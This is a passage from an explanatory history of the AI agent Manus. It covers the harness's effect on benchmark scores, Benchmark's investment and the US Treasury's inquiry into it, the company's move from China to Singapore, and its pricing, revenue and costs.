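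The effect of the software around a model, called a harness, can vary by model. A team at Princeton University ran 14 models on GAIA's validation set in two harnesses, its own Generalist Agent and Hugging Face's Open Deep Research, as described in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025). According to the leaderboard's *GAIA Benchmark*, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a high allowance for reasoning, scored 64 percent in the Princeton harness and 36 percent in the other, at a similar cost of $122 and $114 for the whole test. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored about 50 percent in both.

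The team ran each combination only once, and a fault in how one harness worked with Claude could have caused much of the gap. Still, the comparison shows that the model alone doesn't determine how well a product performs. Manus's self-reported score of 73 percent, with an older Claude model than the one Princeton tested, is consistent with a very good harness, but it would be stronger evidence if somebody else had run the test and blocked the leaked answers.

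The Remote Labor Index points the same way. Manus, whose developer trained no large model of its own, finished slightly ahead of systems from four companies that did. Manus came with its own harness, while Mazeika and colleagues ran models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 in general-purpose ones. The paper does not identify the models that Manus used at the time, so the harness may not explain the whole lead.

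The difference was large for users in March 2025 because Anthropic did not offer them the same service. Its computer-use feature was for developers, who had to supply the computer and write the software that performed each action. Anthropic's chatbot could not search the web until 20 March, two weeks after Manus launched. A person who wanted Claude to research a subject for fifteen minutes and put the findings on a website had no simple way to get this except through a product like Manus. The wrapper also caused some of the problems that annoyed users, including the crashes and the tasks that became too long for the model's context window.

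A stronger version of the objection is that the wrapper was useful but easy to copy. Within days of the launch, programmers from the open-source project MetaGPT released OpenManus, a free imitation whose first version they said took three hours. CAMEL-AI, a research community, released another called OWL and reported a GAIA score of 58 percent. Neither imitation gave ordinary users a finished product, and OWL scored 15 points below Manus, but that gap is small given Manus's five-month head start.

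Manus faced stronger competition from the companies that trained the models. In the October 2025 results, Manus completed six freelance projects and OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent completed three. In later results from the Center for AI Safety, a newer version, Manus 1.6 Max, completed seven, or 2.92 percent, while Anthropic's Opus 4.6 completed ten. Opus 4.6 ran in Claude Cowork, a harness that Anthropic had built for its own customers.

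## American investment and the move to Singapore, April to July 2025

Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm that invested early in eBay, Twitter, Uber and Snap, led a $75 million investment in Butterfly Effect in spring 2025. Several American investors and senators accused Benchmark of helping China, and the US Treasury asked whether the firm should have reported the deal. By mid-July the founders had moved to Singapore, and the company had dismissed most of its staff in China and dropped its plans for a Chinese version of Manus.

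### The Benchmark round

Bloomberg first reported the $75 million investment on 25 April. Its sources put the company's valuation at about $500 million, five times that of the previous round, according to SiliconANGLE. Slashdot's *Meta Just Bought Manus, an AI Startup Everyone Has Been Talking About* quotes a TechCrunch article that says the $500 million includes the new money. The company later confirmed the $75 million but never the valuation, as a Chinese lawyer notes in a chronology on the website of Chambers, a legal publisher.

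Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund, all earlier investors, also took part. The investors did not disclose how much each paid. Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected and once worked in the Obama administration, guessed that Benchmark put in $60 million and the others $15 million. That would have given Benchmark 12 percent of the company, close to the 11 percent it held in Uber after its first investment there, and used about a seventh of Benchmark's current $425 million fund. Chetan Puttagunta, a general partner at Benchmark, joined the board alongside Xiao and another founder, whom the company's announcement calls only Pan.

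Manus and the press give different dates for Benchmark's investment. In December 2025 the company wrote that it had raised the money "prior to our launch", while press reports put the round in April, several weeks after the launch video. Xiao said in March that the company had raised a little over $10 million in two rounds, so Benchmark's money had probably not arrived by then. In the same December post, Manus wrote that it had reached $100 million in recurring revenue "eight months after launch", although more than nine months had passed since the video. The company was probably counting from when it began charging users. If so, Benchmark could have agreed to invest in March or early April, after the video but before what the company now calls its launch, and Bloomberg could have found out a few weeks later.

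Xu thought the price was low. He suspected that Butterfly Effect had accepted a "geopolitical discount" because few American firms would still invest in a Chinese start-up. Investors valued Cognition, the maker of Devin, at $4 billion, and the maker of Cursor was reportedly raising money at a valuation of about $10 billion. Xu acknowledged that both companies had far more revenue than Butterfly Effect, so the comparison does not prove much. His better example was Thinking Machines Lab, a new American company valued at $10 billion with no product or revenue.

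### The Treasury's inquiry

The American government has long screened foreign purchases of American businesses through a committee called CFIUS. Since 2 January 2025 it has also screened some American investments abroad, under the Outbound Investment Security Program, which President Biden ordered in 2023. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group at Georgia Tech, calls it "reverse CFIUS". The program requires American investors to tell the Treasury about certain investments in Chinese companies that work on semiconductors, quantum technology or AI, and bans the most sensitive ones.

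The rules cover an investment only if the company counts as Chinese and does one of the listed kinds of work. For AI, this mostly means developing systems that are for a sensitive purpose, such as surveillance, or that take a great deal of computation to train. If training takes more than 10²³ operations, the investor must notify the Treasury, and above 10²⁵ the investment is illegal. A company counts as Chinese if its registration, headquarters or main business is in China, or if Chinese citizens and companies own at least half of it.

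On 9 May, Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025) reported that the Treasury had asked Benchmark whether the rules covered its investment and, if not, why not. Benchmark had not notified the Treasury because several large American law firms had advised that it did not need to. According to Semafor, the inquiry followed criticism of Benchmark by people in the technology industry. Other firms probably got similar questions, since an article on the legal commentary site Mondaq quoted lawyers who had heard of other inquiries from the Treasury office that runs the program.

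The main legal defence of Benchmark, Manus's largest investor, was that Manus did not develop AI models. Benchmark's lawyers described Manus as a wrapper around models from Anthropic, Alibaba and possibly others, a description critics had used as an insult in March. They argued that Manus had only fine-tuned some of these models, so investing in it did not advance Chinese AI.

Semafor found some evidence against this argument. Ji had written on X in April that the agent showed "emergent capabilities". In 2024 he had also published a series of open models that tried to reproduce the reasoning ability of OpenAI's o1, though he doubted he had the money or time to finish the work. Much of the recent progress in AI had come from such reasoning techniques, which require less computing power than training a large model from scratch, so a well-funded Manus might have contributed to the field. But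 the rules apply to what a company develops, and neither a remark on X nor an unfinished side project shows that Butterfly Effect was developing a model of the size they cover. It was less clear whether further training of Alibaba's Qwen counted as development, and the Treasury had hardly applied its new rules yet.

The lawyers also argued that the company was not really based in China. Its parent company was registered in the Cayman Islands, its employees worked in the United States, Singapore, Japan and China, and it stored its data outside China on cloud servers run by Western companies. This argument was weaker, because registration in the Cayman Islands doesn't exempt a company whose main business is in China or whose owners are mostly Chinese. In April 2025 the founders and most of the staff still lived in China. If Xu's estimate of Benchmark's stake was about right, the founders and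 their Chinese investors probably still owned more than half of the company.

The Internet Governance Project concluded that Manus "apparently falls into" the category covered by the rules, because it was based and operating in China. That reasoning addresses the company's nationality but not its work, and the investment fell outside the rules if the lawyers were right about either one. Even if they were wrong about both, Benchmark had probably only failed to notify the Treasury. Investments that require notice are still allowed, and there is no evidence that Manus had trained a model large enough for the investment to be banned.

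### Critics and defenders in the United States

Josh Wolfe, a co-founder of the investment firm Lux Capital, wrote that Benchmark's investment in Manus "makes zero sense". Delian Asparouhov, a partner at Founders Fund, wrote that Benchmark's partners might not be Chinese assets but were "def assets to China". He later compared the investment to funding the Russian space program in 1972, according to Bloomberg Law's *Benchmark’s Manus Deal Sparks Backlash Over Chinese AI* (2025). Republican senators accused Benchmark of effectively aiding the Chinese government and suggested that Congress should act. One of them, John Cornyn of Texas, criticized the investment in May, according to Fortune (2025).

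Some of the critics competed with Benchmark for deals, but that does not invalidate their criticism. Sequoia Capital had separated from its Chinese arm, now called HSG, after years of political criticism, so Benchmark was going against the trend. It was also investing alongside HSG.

Xu defended the investment on commercial grounds. A venture capital firm expects many of its start-ups to fail and relies on the few that return a hundred times the money. If action by Washington caused Manus to fail, Benchmark would lose its investment, as with any failed start-up, but by staying out it might miss "the next ByteDance of the AI age". He thought the greater danger was to the firm's reputation. His argument explains why the deal made sense for Benchmark, but it doesn't answer the charge that the deal was bad for the United States.

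At a hearing on 8 May, a senator asked Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, about the investment. Smith said that America's great advantage had been to bring the world's best people to the country and give them access to venture capital, and that it should keep doing so, but he did not defend the investment itself. Reed Albergotti, who wrote the Semafor article, thought $75 million was too little to achieve much in AI research, but that the government should still have examined the deal.

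They disagreed mainly about whether Manus was part of China's AI industry or a company that the United States could draw away from it. Chris McGuire, who helped design the investment rules as a Biden administration official, thought by January 2026 that the United States had drawn Manus away. He told The Wire China (2026) that such restrictions were partly meant to get China's best people and companies "to actually defect to our side". By then the inquiry had largely faded as a concern in Washington. Critics had wanted to prevent the investment, but for the moment it had ended with an American company owning Manus.

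### The companies behind Manus

Butterfly Effect was a group of companies with similar names, and the group already had a base in Singapore on paper when Benchmark invested.

| Company | Place and date of registration | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Butterfly Effect Holding | Cayman Islands | Parent of the Singapore company |
| Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd. | Singapore, August 2023 | Official provider of Manus |
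| Butterfly Effect Limited | Hong Kong | Owner of Beijing Red Butterfly |
| Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology | Beijing, April 2022 | Employer of the engineers who built the early Manus |
| Beijing Red Butterfly Technology | Beijing, July 2023 | Affiliated company |

Chinese start-ups often set up a Cayman parent because foreign funds prefer to buy shares in companies governed by familiar, English-style law. The Chambers chronology treats the Cayman company as unconfirmed because a search of public records did not turn up its name, but The Wire China found it. Manus's privacy policy has named the Singapore company as the provider since launch.

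The Wire China took the Singapore registration as a sign that the founders were planning a move as early as 2023, but they may only have wanted the option. Registering a company in Singapore is cheap, and until June 2025 this one used the address of a secretarial firm, which handles paperwork for companies that may have no office of their own.

Sources differ on who owned the original Beijing company. Pandaily found that Xiao left the company's list of shareholders in March 2023, but according to the Wall Street Journal, which the Chambers chronology cites, he still held 28 percent in early 2025. The Wire China found in January 2026 that he was the company's second-largest shareholder and its legal representative, the person who can sign for a company under Chinese law. The later reports are consistent and more likely to be right, though Xiao could have left the list and come back.

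His shareholding also means the Cayman parent did not own all of the Beijing company, where work on Manus had started. The law firm Withers thinks the 2025 reorganisation very likely included a transfer of intellectual property to the Singapore side. The company has not published details of any such transfer, which later mattered a great deal to Chinese regulators.

### How the company left China

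Soon after the Benchmark deal, The Information reported that the company's leaders were discussing a new headquarters outside China. The founders and some investors were also considering splitting the business into two companies, one for China and another, which would own Manus, for the rest of the world.

Xiao, Ji and Zhang moved to Singapore in May, according to The Decoder's *The startup behind Manus AI shuts down its entire China team*. In June the Singapore company changed its registered address to a WeWork shared office, and its updated records listed a Singapore home address for Xiao. On 18 June Zhang told the SuperAI conference in Singapore that the company had its headquarters there and offices in Tokyo and California.

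The dismissals became public on 8 July. *China's Viral AI Agent Startup Manus Relocates to Singapore* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reported that more than 40 core technical employees had moved to Singapore and that the company was laying off staff in China, where it had about 120 people. The article does not make clear whether the 120 included those who had moved. *China's AI agent Manus relocates HQ to Singapore* (Han, 2025) interpreted the figure as including them, which would mean about 80 people lost their jobs. This fits The Decoder's report that several dozen employees were still in China the week before. In March Zhang had described the company as a few dozen people, so either it had grown quickly or he had counted only those working on Manus.

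The company offered the dismissed employees severance of between "N+3" and "2N". In Chinese employment law, N is one month's pay for each year of service, so N+3 adds three months' pay and 2N doubles it. The company was barely three years old, so both formulas gave the longest-serving employees about six months' pay. Someone who had worked there for a year would get four months' pay under N+3 and two under 2N.

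Meanwhile, the company was hiring engineers and data scientists in Singapore. zhangxinyue gave the pay as 8,000 to 16,000 Singapore dollars a month, while Malay Mail (2025) reported 8,000 to 18,000 US dollars. The salaries were probably in US dollars, because zhangxinyue converted the top one to about 110,000 yuan a month, which is right for US dollars but much too high for Singapore dollars. At 110,000 yuan a month, the best-paid engineers in Singapore would earn more than twice the 560,000 yuan a year that the company had advertised in China in March.

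Han found on 11 July that Manus had also cleared its accounts on the Chinese social networks Weibo and Rednote that week. The company also blocked visitors with Chinese internet addresses from its website.

The company had announced in March that it would work with the team behind Alibaba's Qwen on a Chinese version of Manus. Because Claude was not available in China, this version would run on Alibaba's open-source model, according to Caixin Global (2025). On 8 July the Manus website still described the version as under development. Three days later the Weibo post about the partnership was gone, and a former employee told a Chinese news site that the project would not go ahead. The former employee also expected the company to keep no offices or business teams in China. By August its offices there were empty, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Wire China.

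The company kept some ties to China. In January 2026, the Beijing company was still running Monica.cn, a Chinese version of Monica. Zhang had said in July 2025 that the company never offered Monica in China, so he was either mistaken or speaking only of the international product. Meta said after the purchase that it would close the Chinese site.

### Why it left

The company said little in public about its reasons. On 8 July it told The Paper, a Chinese news outlet, that it had adjusted some teams to work more efficiently and would concentrate on its core business, according to Yicai's *Developer of Viral AI Agent Manus Restructures Teams, Cites Efficiency Push* and TechNode (2025). A push for efficiency may explain some of the dismissals, but not why the company would move its best engineers to a more expensive city and delete its social media posts.

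The Internet Governance Project describes a fuller defence from the company, which said it had been international from the beginning and wanted to avoid foreign restrictions and keep using American models such as Claude. Most other explanations come from reporters, unnamed sources and analysts. KrASIA's *Has China become too risky a home for AI startups?* noted that Manus had not explained the move in detail.

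Access to American models was a good reason to leave China. Shen Meng, an analyst at Xiang Song Capital, told zhangxinyue that a company like Manus, which used models from several foreign suppliers, was more exposed to restrictions than one that trained its own. Manus could not easily replace Claude, and Claude's developer, Anthropic, was becoming stricter about China. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped selling to companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based. McGuire argued that Manus's core product would have disappeared if the company had remained Chinese.

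That rule came two months after the dismissals, so it cannot have caused them, although the founders may have anticipated a similar one. It also depended on a company's ownership, which moving to Singapore did not change. But Anthropic continued to supply Manus, which The Wire China took as a sign that American firms no longer considered it a Chinese company.

A source close to Manus told zhangxinyue that the company had moved because it could not get advanced Nvidia chips. The article also cited reports in two Singaporean outlets that the head of research had blamed American export restrictions. This explanation is less convincing. Manus denied it, saying that it did not train large models, according to Malay Mail. Manus also rented its virtual computers, so it needed such chips much less than DeepSeek did.

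Of the explanations for the move, American capital best fits the timing. Semafor's *Singapore-washing isn’t over. Manus may have just done it wrong* (2026) observed that the move came almost immediately after the Treasury's questions. Caixin Global also named American investment restrictions as a reason, along with better access to international markets. Cui Fan, a Beijing professor who advises China's commerce ministry, wrote in January 2026 that the withdrawal was "undoubtedly driven by U.S. regulations restricting investment in China", an effect he had not expected. Cui and McGuire agreed about the cause despite being on opposite sides, though each had a reason to see American policy as powerful.

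The move to Singapore could not settle the Treasury's question about the April investment, which depended on what the company was when the investment was made. It was useful for later deals, because the next American investor or buyer would be dealing with a company run from Singapore. Ownership remained a weak point, since Butterfly Effect kept Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund as shareholders until the sale to Meta. HeyGen, a video company that moved from Shenzhen to Los Angeles, had asked its Chinese investors to sell their shares to American ones.

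The founders' customers had been abroad since Monica. In a 2025 podcast Xiao estimated that users overseas might be five times as willing to pay for software as users in China, and they could pay in dollars. Some of those users did not trust a Chinese company with their files, as the privacy questions in March had shown. By leaving China, Manus gave up a market where it had no finished product and made its product easier to sell in the market it cared about. The move would have made commercial sense even without the Treasury's inquiry, but that does not explain why the company left so quickly.

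The founders also kept their distance from the Chinese state. In early 2025 they declined investment offers from several local governments because they feared the ties would bring scrutiny in Western markets. In May Xiao quickly denied a rumour that the city of Wuhan, where the company had an office, was about to invest. The Wire China reported that the company had also turned down requests for meetings. These refusals are probably better seen as part of the same strategy as the move than as a separate cause of it. But they made it harder to stay, since a famous AI company in China that keeps refusing officials is in an awkward position.

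The most likely explanation is that the founders had long wanted an international company and the Benchmark deal forced them to make Manus one quickly. They already had a Singapore company, foreign customers, Western cloud servers and no state investors. In the three months after the deal, they moved staff to Singapore and abandoned the Chinese market.

They chose Singapore over the United States, where HeyGen and the agent company Genspark had moved. According to RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies, Singapore attracts Chinese AI firms for reasons including its predictable law, use of English and credibility with both Asian and Western investors. Semafor also cites quick visas. Shen called Singapore "neutral ground", which may have mattered to founders who were still Chinese citizens.

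Reports differ on whether the Chinese government agreed to the move. Semafor wrote that Manus had reportedly obtained Beijing's approval. The TechRadar article *Meta's $2b Manus acquisition sparks concerns from Chinese regulators*, citing the Financial Times, reported that officials later examined whether the company had needed an export licence to move. Both may be true, because permission to set up abroad does not necessarily include permission to export technology.

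### "Singapore-washing"

Journalists and analysts often call the move "Singapore-washing". The Financial Times' *Will Chinese companies still move to Singapore after Manus crackdown?* defines this as moving to Singapore to mask a company's Chinese origins and avoid political scrutiny. In AFP's *How China block of AI deal could stop ‘Singapore-washing’*, Wendy Chang of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, uses the term more loosely for firms that want foreign funding, lighter regulation or customers who might be put off by a Chinese image, whether or not they hide their origins.

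The term is usually a criticism. Techgoondu (2026), a Singaporean technology site, associates it with American politicians and analysts who accused Chinese firms of using Singapore's neutrality to get around American scrutiny. Asia Times (2026) attributes the term to the financial press and calls Manus the most visible example.

Singapore's government dislikes the label because China and the United States are two of its closest trading partners. Lee Hsien Loong, the former prime minister, said in 2024 that Chinese companies were welcome, but "we would like to know where you come from". After Meta bought Manus, the opposition politician Andre Low asked in parliament whether the government would discourage firms from using the country as a "flag of convenience" without benefiting its workers.

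Manus's move is usually compared to that of Shein, the fast-fashion company. *The 'Singapore-washing' strategy starts to unwind* (Ang, 2026) describes how Shein moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2021 and promoted its "American values", while nearly 10,000 suppliers in southern China continued to make its clothes. TikTok also based its international headquarters in Singapore and had a Singaporean chief executive, but its owner, ByteDance, stayed in China. Neither company convinced American officials that it was no longer Chinese.

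Manus changed more than either of them. Xin Sun, who teaches Chinese business at King's College London, told Ang that Manus had "moved everything to Singapore" and closed almost all its operations in China. He still called this Singapore-washing, a strategy he thought was credible only for companies that cut their operational ties to China completely. The newsletter taocomms similarly argues that Manus settled in Singapore "substantively, not symbolically" because it moved its managers, dismissed its Beijing staff and shut out Chinese users.

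The case for the label is that the engineers had built Manus in China, and moving them did not change that. In an analysis, the Australian university UTS (2026) calls the move "identity reconstruction" and argues that a company cannot rewrite the history of its technology in this way. Le Xu, a lecturer at the National University of Singapore, told Ang that Western regulators now look beyond a company's legal headquarters to its ownership, suppliers, data and control. Manus had changed its operations far more than its ownership. Xiao kept his shares in the Beijing company, and Chinese funds kept theirs in the group. The founders also kept their Chinese citizenship.

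The label is unfair to Manus if it means a headquarters in name only, because the founders and core engineers did move. But it fits quite well as a description of playing down a Chinese origin. The company had left its Chinese base off Monica's website and its team off the Manus site, and it emptied its Chinese accounts without explaining why. Manus therefore did poorly on Lee's condition that companies be open about where they came from.

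Some analysts objected more to the timing of the move than to the move. Grace Shao, who writes the newsletter AI Proem, told Semafor that Singapore-washing "was not really intended to be a last minute step". Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, told the Financial Times that founders who want to avoid attention should leave China before they become successful. For Manus, that would have meant leaving before March 2025, when Chinese state television covered its launch.

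## Users, prices and revenue, March to December 2025

Manus began charging on 28 March 2025, when the founders still lived in China and most of the two million people on the waiting list had no access. By December the company reported more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue. It was private and published no accounts, so the best way to test its figures is to compare them with one another and with outside estimates.

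### Subscriptions and credits

Manus started with two monthly plans. TMTPost's *AI Agent Manus Unveils Pricing Plans* (2025) reported that Starter cost $39 and included 3,900 credits, while Pro cost $199 and included 19,900. A credit cost one cent on both plans, but Pro subscribers could run five tasks at once instead of two and had access to a high-performance mode and experimental features.

Longer and more complex tasks used more credits. In the company's example, Manus took 40 minutes and 600 credits, or $6, to design a personal website and put it online. A Starter subscription covered six of these a month. The Standard's *Chinese AI agent Manus opens registration for free* reported that an article of several thousand Chinese characters had used about 200 credits. Sacra put the usual range at 200 to 900 credits per task, which had to cover the language model, the virtual computer and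 any outside data services. At those rates, a Starter subscription covered 4 to 19 tasks a month.

Bloomberg Law's *China's Manus Turns Its AI Agent Into a $39 Subscription* (2025) called this aggressive pricing for a product still in beta testing, and said the higher price was in line with ChatGPT Pro. The company seems to have expected objections. In its announcement on X, it promised to work on "usage rates to provide better value for our users", according to PYMNTS's *AI Agent Developer Manus Adds Mobile App and Subscription Plans*.

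When Manus opened to everyone on 13 May, it added a free daily task and a cheaper plan called Basic. The free task came as 300 credits that were added at midnight and expired if unused, according to a company notice reposted in *If you ever curious about Manus now has a free plan*. Basic included 1,900 credits a month, and twice as many in the first month.

Ludditus' *I sort of tested Manus AI* (2025) listed bonuses of 1,000 credits for early users, 500 for recruiting a friend and 100 for rating a finished task. Subscribers also got the 300 daily credits. A free user who spent them every day would get about 9,000 a month, more than twice what Starter included. But few people have a suitable task every day, and 300 credits would cover only half of the sample website. A subscription was therefore mainly useful for large tasks, or for several tasks on the same day.

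| Plan | Introduced | Monthly price | Monthly credits at introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | May 2025 | $19 | 1,900 |
| Starter, later Plus | March 2025 | $39 | 3,900 |
| Pro | March 2025 | $199 | 19,900 |

The three prices were unchanged in August, according to The Paper. By December the company had renamed its plans again and was selling annual subscriptions. Wang (2025), in *AI Overseas Commercialization*, described a Pro plan with four price options and a Team plan that was still in testing. The Team plan cost $40 a month or $400 a year per user, with a minimum of two users. Sacra describes what is probably an earlier Team plan, at $39 a month per user with a minimum of five. If so, the smallest team subscription fell from $195 a month to $80.

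Users complained mainly that they could not tell in advance how many credits a task would need. Butler (2025), in *Manus AI Pricing*, wrote that the billing "can feel unpredictable at higher tiers". Butler works for Lindy, which sells a competing agent, but the complaint is reasonable because nobody knows at the start how many steps an agent will take.

A flat price would have been easier to understand, but Manus could have lost money on its most active users. Wang explains that a few such users often consume most of an AI product's computing power. Wang's article reads like an advertisement for Stripe, the payment company Manus used, but this point applies whichever company handles the payments.

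### Who used Manus and who paid

By June, teachers were using Manus to make interactive lessons, small businesses to produce marketing material, researchers to summarise studies in several languages and students to build portfolio websites, according to the company's *What we saw in the past three months*. The company chose these examples and did not publish how many customers were in each group.

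Within a month of its launch, Manus had users in more than 200 countries and regions. The team used Stripe from the start, which let it charge in 31 currencies, including yen and Saudi riyals. In Monica's early days, most of its paying users had been in North America while its staff were in China, and Wang reports that requests for help with payments sometimes went unanswered for days.

The largest markets by revenue were Japan, the Middle East and the United States, according to Sacra. Manus had named the same three as targets in May, KrASIA's *AI agent platform Manus drops invite-only barrier* reported. Mobile app downloads followed a different pattern, according to estimates from Appfigures, a firm that tracks app stores, published in *Meta's Mega Acquisition of Manus AI Isn't Just About The Tech* (Ariel, 2026). Brazil came first with 1.4 million downloads in 2025, nearly three times the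 471,000 in the United States, and Egypt, India and Saudi Arabia were also in the top five. Saudi Arabia fits both lists, but many people in the other countries probably used only the free credits.

Huxiu's *Manus的生存悖论* (2026) cites a report by the Chinese news site 36Kr that Manus had 4.5 million registered users in December 2025, of whom more than 200,000 used it each day and about 5 percent paid. That is about 225,000 subscribers. If they brought in $100 million a year, they paid an average of $37 a month each. This is close to the price of the $39 plan, so the user and revenue figures support each other.

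Appfigures estimated the same number of app downloads, 4.5 million, by the end of the year, so somebody may have mistaken downloads for registrations. If so, the number of registered users could be higher and the paying share lower, because many people used Manus only through its website. Ariel's remark that Manus had "millions of paying users" is wrong, because even one million people on the cheapest plan would have paid $228 million a year.

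Web traffic also suggests a product of moderate size. Similarweb (2025), which estimates web traffic, ranked the Manus site 3,019th in the world in November. It gave no visit count for Manus, but the site of the code editor Cursor, ranked nine places higher, had 16.3 million visits, so Manus probably had a similar number. ChatGPT had 5.8 billion. The average visit to Manus lasted over eight minutes, compared with six and a half for ChatGPT. Part of that difference may be time spent waiting for the agent to finish.

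### The releases that brought in money

The company added features all year, and several gave people a reason to subscribe or choose a more expensive plan. The mobile apps came out in late March, and image generation followed on 16 May. Wide Research, released in July, was at first available only on the $199 plan, and a job that ran a hundred sub-agents could also use a lot of credits.

Manus 1.5, released on 16 October, was the most commercially important release. The agent had been able to make simple websites since March, but it could now build complete web applications with user accounts, a database and a custom web address. According to Manus, it could also test the finished application and fix faults before handing it over. Someone who runs a booking site on Manus has a reason to keep subscribing, because they will want changes and visitor statistics, whereas a customer who orders a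 report may need nothing more for months.

The release of Manus 1.5 also effectively lowered prices. The full version was for subscribers, while a cheaper one, Manus-1.5-Lite, was open to everyone. Lite used half the usual credits for subscribers, so a subscription covered twice as many tasks on Lite. The company could probably afford this because the average task took about a quarter of the time it had in April.

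The reported gains in quality were smaller than the gain in speed. The company's internal tests showed a 15 percent improvement in quality, and user satisfaction rose by 6 percent. If Manus 1.5 increased sales, the new applications, greater speed and lower price probably contributed more than better answers.

On 11 November the company added payments to the applications that Manus built. Users could set up and test a shop before registering with Stripe. That month Manus also became a launch partner for Microsoft Agent 365, which let companies use the agent inside Microsoft's office software. Manus 1.6 Max followed in December. These releases came too late to have much effect on 2025 revenue.

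### What the revenue figures measure

Butterfly Effect first disclosed its revenue on 20 August, when Ji said at a Stripe event in Singapore that the run rate had reached $90 million. A run rate is the revenue of a short period, usually a month, scaled up to a year. Deep News' *Manus Reveals Revenue Run Rate of $90 Million* (2025) noted that Ji did not explain how he calculated the figure, but that it would mean about $7.5 million a month.

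The $90 million covered the whole company, including Monica, but most of it came from Manus subscriptions, according to KrASIA's *Manus maker reports USD 90 million run rate* (2025). It was a large sum for an AI start-up with Chinese founders. TechNode (2025) compared it with $35 million in recurring revenue for the video company HeyGen in 2024 and $70 million for the products of the model developer MiniMax.

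Ji stressed accurate disclosure and said that companies cannot count annual prepayments for AI products as revenue. Suppose a customer pays $400 in August for a year's subscription. The company earns about $33 of that in August and the rest over the next eleven months. If it counts the whole $400 as August revenue and multiplies by twelve, that customer adds $4,800 to the run rate. *AI Agent Startup Manus Reports Nearly $100 Million Run Rate* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports that, according to Xiao, a wrong calculation would put Manus above $120 million. The founders chose the lower figure of nearly $100 million, which is a reason to trust it.

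On 17 December Manus announced that it had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue and that its total run rate was over $125 million. Annual recurring revenue counts only subscriptions, while the total also includes "usage-based and other revenue", presumably extra credits and perhaps Monica. The August figure of $90 million was also a total, so it should be compared with the $125 million.

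According to the announcement, Manus had also processed more than 147 trillion tokens and created more than 80 million virtual computers since its launch. That is about 280,000 computers a day, or 1.4 for each of the 200,000 daily users 36Kr reported. This is plausible because Manus starts a new computer for each task. The company had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco. Its run rate was $1.2 million per employee, although a good part of that went to suppliers of models and computers.

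Appfigures' estimates are the best outside check on Manus's revenue because they don't depend on the company's announcements. Appfigures estimated that the mobile apps earned $1.5 million in August and $2 million in December. The company's run rate implied total monthly revenue of $7.5 million in August and $10.4 million in December, so the apps accounted for about a fifth in both months. App revenue rose by a third between those months, and the run rate rose by 39 percent. The estimates don't cover the other four-fifths of revenue, but they make it unlikely that the company invented its growth.

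### Growth from August to December

The company also said in December that it had grown by more than 20 percent a month since releasing Manus 1.5. That rate is hard to reconcile with its other figures unless growth had stopped earlier in the autumn.

Going from $90 million to $125 million in the four months after 20 August requires growth of about 9 percent a month. Manus 1.5 came out two months before the December announcement. Growth of 20 percent a month for two months multiplies revenue by 1.2 × 1.2, or 1.44, so the run rate in mid-October would have been

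$125 million ÷ 1.44 = $87 million.

If growth was faster than 20 percent, the October figure was even lower. The run rate had therefore not grown since August, when Ji said it was "about to hit $100 million", and may have fallen slightly.

This calculation assumes that the 20 percent refers to the total run rate and that the company measured the run rate the same way both times. It also assumes that "over $125 million" means only slightly over. If the December figure were $130 million, the October figure would be $90 million, the same as in August.

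The company may have used a looser method and compared November with October, since November was the only full month between the release and 17 December. If the $125 million was based on November's revenue, the October run rate was at most $104 million, and revenue had grown by seven or eight percent a month since August. If the 20 percent applied only to subscriptions, their value in mid-October was at most about $69 million, but the company did not publish a separate subscription figure for August for comparison.

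Appfigures estimated that app revenue grew in every month of 2025 except September, which suggests a pause. This would not be surprising, since OpenAI had released ChatGPT Agent in July and people who subscribed out of curiosity in the spring had had time to cancel. Revenue most likely grew very fast until August, stalled for some weeks and then grew quickly again after Manus 1.5. The company's count starts in October, so it would leave out the stall.

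### Whether customers stayed

The company never published how many customers kept paying, although the term "recurring revenue" implies that they will. In *Manus AI 100M USD ARR*, a discussion that ms7892 started on the programmers' forum Hacker News, the reader mertbio objected that such revenue often does not recur, especially at a company only eight months old. Another reader joked that the same method would turn $200 of sales in the last minute into $105 million a year.

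In *Retention Is All You Need*, Rodriguez and Immerman (2025) analysed hundreds of AI companies for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They found many "AI tourists", who sign up and leave after a couple of months. They recommended measuring retention from the third month, when most of these customers have gone. Manus attracted an unusual amount of publicity, so it probably had many such customers in the spring. A subscription does not show that a customer will renew it, although Deep News took the company's reliance on subscriptions as a sign of strong retention.

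The app figures give some indirect evidence that customers stayed. Monthly downloads peaked at one million in May and fell to about 250,000 by September, yet app revenue was higher in December than in August. If most subscribers had left within a few months, the smaller number of new users could hardly have replaced them. Some of the increase may have come from customers upgrading to a more expensive plan, but those customers had also stayed.

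### What the tokens cost

The number of tokens gives a rough estimate of what Manus paid for its models. The total must include text that the models read repeatedly, because 147 trillion tokens is about 1.8 million for each of the 80 million computers, more than the models could take in at once. Most of these tokens therefore qualified for the lower price that providers charge for text they have already processed. At Anthropic's price of $0.30 per million, 147 trillion tokens would cost about $44 million.

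The true cost would be higher if Manus had paid list prices throughout, because new text and the models' output cost more than repeated text. If all of Manus's work followed the pattern of the earlier 50-step task, the total would be about $84 million.

| Assumption | Cost of 147 trillion tokens |
|---|---|
| All input from the cache, at $0.30 per million | $44 million |
| Same mix of new text, repeated text and output as the 50-step task | $84 million |
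| All input at the full price of $3 per million | $441 million |

Manus could not have paid the highest of these sums, since it had raised only about $85 million from investors. But caching errors and the use of more expensive models would have raised the real cost toward that figure. None of the three estimates includes the cost of virtual computers, outside data services or staff.

Discounts and cheaper models would have lowered the bill. According to an attendee's notes on a talk by Zhang, *Manus: Building the hands for AI*, the company had cut its costs to an eighth since March by negotiating discounts with Anthropic and OpenAI and redesigning the system to use fewer tokens. If that applied to the average of $2 per task that The Information reported in March, a task cost about 25 cents by the time of the talk, and 80 million tasks would cost $20 million. The company could not have afforded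 the $160 million they would have cost at $2 each, so the average must have fallen well below $2, unless a large share of the 80 million computers were used by sub-agents working on the same task.

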